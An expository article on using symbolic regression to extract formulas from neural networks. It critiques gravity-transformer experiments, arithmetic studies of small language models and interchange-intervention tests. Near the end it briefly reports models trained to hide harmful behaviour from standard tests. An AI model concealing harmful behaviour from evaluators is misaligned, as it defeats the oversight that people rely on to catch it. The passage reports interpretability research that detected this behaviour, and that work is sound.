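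Twenty-three scientists and doctoral students rated how closely the recovered formulas resembled the true ones. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance (lower means closer to the true formula) and 0.005 with R². The survey included only problems on which the two measures gave different formulas the better score, and the raters judged resemblance, which is what edit distance measures. The near-zero correlation for R² may therefore not hold for formulas in general.

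A formula can have a high R² and still include dummy variables, which are random numbers irrelevant to the problem. With dummies added to the easy problems, the rate at which a program called DSR reached an R² above 0.999 rose from 63% to 77%, but its solution rate fell from 47% to 10%. Across all the problems with dummies, about 45% of its formulas that passed the R² threshold contained a dummy. Some dummies had values as small as 10⁻³³, so a formula could include one without visibly affecting its predictions. The test is still fairly easy, because random numbers are easier to reject than an irrelevant quantity that rises and falls with a relevant one.

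Someone distilling a network can use dummy variables without knowing the true formula, by adding a column of random numbers to the search's inputs. If the column appears in the resulting formula, the search has fitted chance patterns in the sample. Adding the column to the network's training data too would test whether the network learned to depend on it.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) scores prediction and form separately, and calls a formula that predicts well but has the wrong form a "predictive alternative". Even when the form is right, a program that includes a language model may have recalled it from memory, so *LLM-SRBench* rewrites familiar equations in unusual forms. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on research at Tsinghua University, describes a program that recovered 94% of these rewritten equations, and 73% when the researchers removed the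 variables' meanings and the scientific context.

### Five laws of gravity from one transformer

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used symbolic regression to test whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from past positions, without giving it masses or forces. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

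They then fine-tuned the transformer, training it further on the new task of outputting the size of the gravitational force on a planet. The new training data covered 9,000 systems of one planet and one star, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They tested the transformer on the points most similar to the training examples.

Finally, they drew 1,000 test points at random and ran PySR on the transformer's force predictions, with the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as inputs. The search could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, up to a size of 20. Newton's law, m₁m₂/r², needs only eight nodes with these operators. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies:

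| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

An "oracle" served as a comparison. It received the true state of each system, including the masses, and predicted the force from the two most similar labelled cases. PySR found Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search settings were good enough to recover the law when the predictions were accurate.

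The teacher in this distillation was the fine-tuned force predictor. The R² of 0.9999 belongs to the orbit predictor it started from, and the five formulas do not describe how that network predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues reason indirectly about the orbit predictor, arguing that if it had organised its inputs by Newtonian quantities, it should have been easy to adapt to forces.

### How well the formulas fit their teacher

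Vafa and colleagues give no fidelity score for any of the five formulas, but the simulation's settings show that at least one formula must match the network very poorly. The planets' masses ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, and the stars' from 0.5 to 5. Suppose the search used these units. If m₁ is the planet's mass, 2.19m₁ is at most about 0.002, its cosine is 1 to five decimal places, and the second formula gives cos(1) = 0.54 for every planet. If m₂ is the planet's mass, e^m₂ stays between 1 and 1.001, and the fifth formula always gives about 0.86. Either way, one formula is practically constant, and the R² of a constant cannot be above zero.

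The second, third and fifth formulas also leave out r, so they give the same force at every point in an orbit. At the simulation's average eccentricity, the true force varies by a factor of about 2.5 over each orbit.

The evidence doesn't establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". All five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes one function. If no short formula fits that function, a search may well return a different bad formula for each random sample. Scoring each formula on the other four samples would have shown whether it described the network beyond its own 1,000 points.

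The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the transformer had to predict a force that depends on the planet's mass without receiving that mass. The orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, since every star was at least 500 times heavier than its planets. The transformer could only have inferred it from the two labelled points in each test system.

However, two of their other tests avoid this problem. In one, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were still poor. In the other, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, so that both masses affected the motion. PySR returned m₁/e^r, which correctly decreases with distance and grows with one of the masses, but is not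 Newton's law. Together, these tests are good evidence that the transformers had not learned Newton's law, although the five formulas are poor evidence of what the first transformer had learned instead.

### Teachers that represent forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the problem was the way the transformer was set up. They made three changes in a simpler simulation:

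1. *Continuous coordinates.* Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which starts out random. Neighbouring positions were therefore unrelated until training connected them. In the trained transformer, the best linear function of these lists matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves as inputs.
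2. *Noise during training.* With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the forecasts much more stable.
3. *A short context.* They reduced the number of past positions available to the transformer from 100 to 2.

The third change brought out the forces. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

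r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the position and a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With only two positions, the transformer has to work out this bend from where the planet is. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

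Liu and colleagues tested this with *linear probes*, which approximate a known quantity by a weighted sum of a network's internal values. For the force, the best probe had an R² of about 0.999 with two positions and 0.9 with 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, it had an R² of about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100.

Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula, so their experiment doesn't show whether PySR would have found Newton's law in the short-context transformer. PySR could not have found the whole law, because the sun had the same strength in every simulated orbit. The data could reveal 1/r² but not how the force depends on mass. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more.

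The transformer with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two. A researcher who chose the most accurate teacher would therefore have picked the one that represented forces less well.

Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. According to Vafa and colleagues, it was a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. Those laws connect force to acceleration, so the network only had to learn how the force depends on the bodies and the distance between them, as in the particle simulations of Cranmer and colleagues. The result of Lemos and colleagues is evidence for the law of gravitation if the laws of motion are true, but it is not evidence for the laws of motion.

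### A correct law without its mechanism

Kepler's laws describe planetary orbits accurately without explaining them. MechBench, a benchmark built by Tsinghua researchers, measures this gap between describing and explaining. It has 512 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, made by altering known mechanisms so that textbook answers no longer apply. An AI agent receives observations and some scientific background, but no teacher network, and has to find both the law that the observations follow and the hidden mechanism behind it.

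To check a mechanism, the benchmark requires a quantity that the law alone doesn't determine. In the planetary example, this could be the acceleration that keeps a planet in orbit. The researchers also removed problems when they found another plausible mechanism that would produce the same observations.

机器之心 reports results on a core set of 80 problems for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on two different models:

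| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered the law | 35.00% | 72.50% |
| Recovered the mechanism | 13.75% | 47.50% |
| Missed the mechanism after finding the law | 64.29% | 43.10% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found 28 laws and 11 mechanisms. When the researchers gave it the correct law, it still recovered only 45% of the mechanisms, so finding the law was not the only obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent found twice as many laws and more than three times as many mechanisms, but it still missed the mechanism in 25 of the 58 cases where it had the law. Real problems may be harder in one respect, because nobody has removed the cases with several possible mechanisms. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap on other scientific tasks, where the strongest agents predicted about as well as human scientists but scored much lower on scientific insight.

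Sometimes no experiment could identify the mechanism. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) examined a benchmark of simulated worlds that scored agents higher for attributing one force to a "fractional operator", a generalised kind of derivative, than to an ordinary power law. That operator gives a force proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2α), where α is a constant. With α = 0.5, this is 1/r². Each description can be converted exactly into the other, so an agent could get the higher score only by guessing or by using information outside the experiments.

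### Testing a proposed law

When the truth is unknown, a researcher can still look for signs that a formula is not a law, starting by repeating the work. Rerunning the search with a new random seed tests whether the formula depends on the seed, a new sample of inputs tests whether it depends on particular points, and a newly trained teacher tests whether it depends on one network's errors. A law should also fit the other samples with its constants unchanged.

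Repeating the procedure cannot reveal a mistake that every run makes. Cranmer et al. and Tan et al. each obtained gravity formulas that left out the mass of the receiving particle, because their networks could account for that mass in another component.

Checking units takes only a minute. The argument of a cosine has to be a pure number, so the 2.19 in cos(2.19m₁) must mean 2.19 per solar mass, which would make 0.46 solar masses special in nature. The first of the five formulas adds 1/r, an inverse distance, to m₂, a mass. That only makes sense if m₂ has an unwritten conversion factor that equals 1 in the researchers' units. A real law can contain constants with units, but each one is a further claim about the world. Checking units won't reveal a wrong exponent, because Gm₁m₂/r³ is also consistent if G has different units.

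Checking extreme cases can catch other errors. *Beyond Equation Search* (2026) judges proposed explanations partly by their limiting behaviour, the direction of each variable's effect, and which changes leave the result the same. All five gravity formulas fail such checks. None goes to zero as the distance grows or as either mass shrinks to zero. In the first formula, making m₂ heavier weakens the force. The fourth is negative for about half of its inputs, although the size of a force cannot be negative. These checks rely on knowing how the quantity should behave, so they are less useful for a phenomenon that nobody understands.

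The strongest test is to fix the constants and then predict the result of a new experiment. That result has to be measured, because running the teacher on the new inputs only tests fidelity. The remaining candidates should also disagree about the result. More observations of Mars would hardly distinguish 1/r² from the exponential, but at Jupiter's distance their predictions differ by a factor of 11.

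*LLM-IDEA* shows how much the choice of experiments can affect the precision of an estimate. In one simulated world, the agent had to estimate the size of a hidden extra dimension to within 0.30. The standard set of experiments would have given a standard error of 1.19, and a set chosen to measure that size precisely reduced it to 0.026.

It helps if the new experiment is also of a different kind. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, trained networks on simulated electrical recordings of a nerve cell, without giving them the hidden "gates" that control the current in the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The error in predicting the cell's response dropped sharply once a network had three internal variables, so a researcher who looked only at that error would have stopped there. But when they stimulated the cell differently, recovery of the gates kept improving up to five or six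 variables.

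## Reading the formula as an account of how the network computes

There is more than one way to multiply two numbers. A machine can multiply a by b directly, or it can add them, subtract them, square both results and take a quarter of the difference:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

For 7 and 5, the second method computes 12, 2, 144 and 4 before reaching 35. The two methods give the same result for every pair of numbers, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. A network trained to multiply might use either method, or a third, such as adding logarithms. PySR would probably return ab whichever method the network used, because it favours short expressions.

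*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks, one that feeds signals back into itself and one that passes them along a one-way chain. At the moment of response, both have the same probability of each output for every input, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

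Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. The two models were 99% and 97% accurate.

### Arithmetic in a small language model

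Tan and colleagues used symbolic regression to study how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, does arithmetic. The tasks were adding and multiplying three-digit numbers, counting the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. They asked questions such as "What is 30 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit?", used a program to extract a number from each reply, and ran PySR on the results.

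SymTorch's *LLM Learned Operations*, the notebook for this experiment, shows the formula that PySR selected for temperature:

F = x(1.678 + 1/(x − 168.86) + 1/(x − 129.65) + 1/(x − 51.87)) + 32.11

The correct rule is 1.8x + 32. (The paper prints the selected formula without some of its brackets, and that version gives about 32 °F for 30 °C.) The three fractions have *poles*, which are inputs where the denominator is zero and the value shoots off to infinity. All three poles lie just below a whole number:

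| Celsius | Correct Fahrenheit | Selected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86 | 81 |
| 51 | 124 | 58 |
| 52 | 126 | 510 |
| 53 | 127 | 167 |
| 169 | 336 | 1,544 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of these tasks right but adds "systematic biases", which they connect to known theoretical limits of transformers. But a few isolated wrong values would produce the same kind of formula, because a pole next to a whole number is a compact way to fit one bad point. Tan and colleagues sampled only 50 whole-number temperatures between −20 and 199. Adding the pole near 169 cut the mean squared error from 35,147 to 6,492, and a single value about 1,200 degrees too high would explain the whole drop, since 1,200²/50 = 28,800.

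The addition results look similar. The plain sum x₀ + x₁ had a mean squared error of 8,858 over 50 pairs. In one run, adding one term with a pole near x₀ = 69 reduced this to 1,657. A single answer wrong by 600 would account for that drop almost exactly. A second search in the notebook, on the same 50 answers, selected a different formula. One formula contains 1/sin(x₀) and the other 1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80), so at most one of them could describe what the model does.

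Some of the errors may come from the extraction program rather than the model. In one reply printed in the notebook, the model works through the conversion of 30 °C and correctly ends at 86. The extraction program would return 54 from that reply, because 54 is the first number that directly follows an equals sign. The teacher in this distillation was therefore the language model and the extraction program together.

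### The correct expression was already there

In the notebook, the Pareto fronts for addition and multiplication include the correct equations, as Tan and colleagues report for every task except counting. The front for temperature includes a straight line, 2.08x + 19.07, which has the right form but the wrong constants.

The formula PySR presents as the "learned operation" depends on the selection rule, even though the model and its answers stay the same. For addition, PySR's default rule excluded x₀ + x₁ because its error was over the cutoff, and picked an expression of complexity 22 with a score of 0.11. The "score" setting would have picked x₀ + x₁, which scored 1.42. Changing the setting would not have helped with temperature, because the highest-scoring formula there is x(1.889 + 1/(x − 168.86)), which still has a pole.

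The model did worst at counting, and the formula for that task is no easier to interpret. The notebook used 25 random strings of four binary digits, but only 16 distinct strings are possible. The selected formula has seven adjustable constants and a complexity of 29, so it is little more than a compressed list of the answers. The theoretical limits that the paper mentions concern exact counting in strings of unlimited length, so they don't prevent a transformer from counting correctly in 16 short strings.

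Asking the model a few more questions would show whether the temperature formula describes a real bias. At 51, 52 and 53 °C, the formula predicts answers of about 58, 510 and 167, while a model that converts correctly would answer 124, 126 and 127. The researchers should keep the full replies, check the extracted numbers by hand and try several wordings. If the model answers correctly at 51 and 53, the formula's pole is an artefact of the search, even if something went wrong at 52.

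Those questions would test only the model's answers, so even if all three predictions were right, we still wouldn't know whether the model calculates reciprocals. To study how a model computes its answers, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The paper identified neurons associated with each digit position and replaced their values with those from a different sum. Replacing the values of the hundreds-digit neurons mainly changed the hundreds digit of the answer.

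SymTorch's own example is consistent with this. When asked for 972 + 373, the small model answered 1445 instead of 1345, which is wrong only in the hundreds digit. A model that works digit by digit could easily make this mistake. The search took only the two whole numbers as inputs, not their digits, so it had no simple way to express such an error.

### Replacing layers with formulas

Distilling one component at a time brings a formula closer to how the network computes, because the formula has to reproduce intermediate values. Tan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small language model from their compression tests. Each of its 28 layers contains a feed-forward block, which transforms the internal values for each word separately. As before, they compressed each block's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted a formula to each of the 8 outputs.

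They chose the layers greedily. They replaced each block on its own, ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose, and then replaced them together in that order, starting with the least harmful. They also ran two controls. One skipped the blocks entirely, and the other compressed the inputs and outputs but kept the original blocks. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79, and the table shows the increases:

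| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression alone | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

The first replacement raised perplexity by only 0.444, or about 4%, largely because the greedy procedure had picked a block that the model barely needed. Skipping that block raised perplexity by 0.565, so the formulas avoided about a fifth of the damage from removing it. With ten layers replaced, the formulas avoided about half the damage, although perplexity nearly tripled.

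Not every layer can be replaced this way. In the second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982.

The comparison with compression is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from compression rather than the formulas, and the figures for one to three layers agree. With seven layers, however, perplexity rose by 6.4 with the formulas and by 10.1 with compression alone. A perfect copy of the compressed blocks would have the same perplexity as compression alone, so the formulas must differ from those blocks in a way that happens to help. Perhaps the original blocks respond badly to compressed inputs, which are unlike any they received in training.

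A third control, replacing the block with its average output alone, would have shown how much of the benefit came from the formulas. Reconstructing 1,536 outputs from 8 numbers normally adds back that average, but skipping the block leaves it out.

The experiment shows that short formulas can do part of these blocks' job on text like the WikiText articles used for fitting. It provides no evidence about the steps inside a block, which expands its 1,536 inputs to 8,960 values before reducing them again. The formulas are also hard to read as explanations, because each of their 32 variables is a weighted mixture of all 1,536 inputs, and someone would have to find out what each mixture represents.

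### The problem with proxies

A formula is one kind of *proxy*, a simpler model that researchers study in place of the original. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal mechanisms), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms. A proxy can therefore contain a mechanism that the original doesn't have, or lack one that it does. Finding no mechanism for deception in a proxy doesn't show that the original has none.

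Matching a network's internal values doesn't show how the network computes them, because a proxy may reconstruct them with a different algorithm, as Barez and colleagues point out. This limit applies to the layer formulas. A formula can even depend on different input variables from its teacher, like the earlier formula 0.99x₂, and then fail on new data.

The review's main suggestion is to test the proxy with *interchange interventions*. A researcher matches a quantity in the proxy with a place in the network, changes both in the same way, and checks whether the outputs still agree. Researchers could also train proxies to pass this test.

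*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as three steps, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are internal values. Replacing the second layer with a formula changes the function f₂. An interchange intervention keeps all three functions and replaces an internal value, such as part of H₂, with the value it had on a different input.

### Testing an intermediate quantity

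The multiplication example shows how the test works. The proposed account is that the network calculates s = a + b and d = a − b, and then (s² − d²)/4. The test of s has six steps:

1. *Find a candidate place.* Record the network's internal values for many inputs, and look for a unit or a combination of units that tracks a + b.
2. *Choose a base input.* With a = 7 and b = 5, s is 12, d is 2 and the output is 35.
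3. *Choose a donor input.* With a = 9 and b = 1, s is 10, d is 8 and the output is 9.
4. *Make the swap in the formula.* Take s from the donor and keep d from the base. The formula gives (10² − 2²)/4 = 24.
5. *Make the same swap in the network.* Run the donor input and save the values at the candidate place. Then run the base input, overwrite the values there with the saved ones, and let the network finish.
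6. *Compare and repeat.* Do this for many pairs of inputs, and report the share in which the network's output matches the formula's prediction.

The prediction of 24 differs from both original outputs, which makes the result informative:

| Network's output after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 24 | The place carries the sum, and later steps use it as the formula predicts |
| 35 | The place has no effect, or the network also gets the sum from somewhere else |
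| 9 | The place carries everything needed for the answer, not just the sum |

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) swaps a network's whole internal state between two sequences. If the swap doesn't change the network's later behaviour, the network can't be relying on that state alone, and may be going back to earlier symbols.

Researchers can also remove components instead of swapping their values. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identified neurons that a language model used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. Keeping these neurons and setting the others in the late feed-forward blocks to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing only these neurons showed that the model needed them. Such tests locate the neurons that matter, but an interchange test also checks what quantity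 they carry.

### What a passed test leaves open

A network that multiplies a and b directly could pass the test of s. Suppose it stores a in one unit and b in another. A researcher who is free to change combinations of units can raise or lower both values by the same amount, which changes their sum but not their difference. If the base input is 7 and 5, setting the sum to 10 this way changes the stored values to 6 and 4, which the network multiplies to get 24. The formula also predicts 24, but the network never squares anything. The researcher would need to test for s² and d² as well, and check that the part of the network thought to store s² holds the same value when s is 10 and when it is −10.

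Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two incompatible algorithms for XOR both passed the interchange test perfectly, each at several places in the network.

The number of trials also matters. A study by He and colleagues tested claims that a small set of attention heads carries an answer. A claim counted as true if swapping the heads' values changed the model's answer in more than a chosen share of cases. When the true share was just below that threshold, estimates from 100 prompts confirmed the false claim 38% of the time. A score of 92% on 100 swaps is therefore weak evidence that the true rate exceeds 90%.

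Barez and colleagues describe a case where researchers studied networks' internals carefully and still had to revise their explanation repeatedly. The networks had learned group operations, which are abstract rules for combining elements. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. An interchange test is most useful for ruling out an account. If a formula fails the test on well-chosen intermediate quantities, it doesn't describe the network's steps, however high its fidelity.

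### When a description of the function is enough

Many people who distill a network don't need to know the steps it computes. An engineer replacing a slow component needs the right outputs quickly enough. Someone checking a temperature converter wants to know which temperatures it gets wrong. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position in which an explanation only has to predict a network's behaviour or help people control it, and several incompatible explanations can be acceptable.

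Tan and colleagues draw a similar view from physics, where useful equations are deliberately inexact. Newton's F = ma leaves out drag and relativity, and including them would make the equation harder to understand for little gain in accuracy. A formula can likewise summarize a component well without reproducing its thousands of operations.

Whether a formula describes function or method also depends on the level of detail. A formula for one component describes only that component's function, but formulas for all the components, joined as the network joins them, partly describe the whole network's method. In the graph networks whose messages matched forces, for example, the formula for a message identifies an intermediate quantity that the network uses, though it leaves out how hundreds of hidden units produce that quantity.

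Safety is a harder case. Barez and colleagues ask whether people would still need to understand a model's internals if its safety could be guaranteed another way. They think partial understanding together with checks on behaviour may be enough for general AI services, though perhaps not where the stakes are high. They also describe models trained to hide harmful behaviour from standard tests. Researchers detected this behaviour from the models' internal values, but a formula fitted to the outputs in those tests would have missed it.

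A description of a network's function is also not enough to repair the network. To correct the hundreds digit in a language model's sums without retraining the whole model, an engineer has to know which neurons produce that digit, and a formula in x₀ and x₁ does not identify them.
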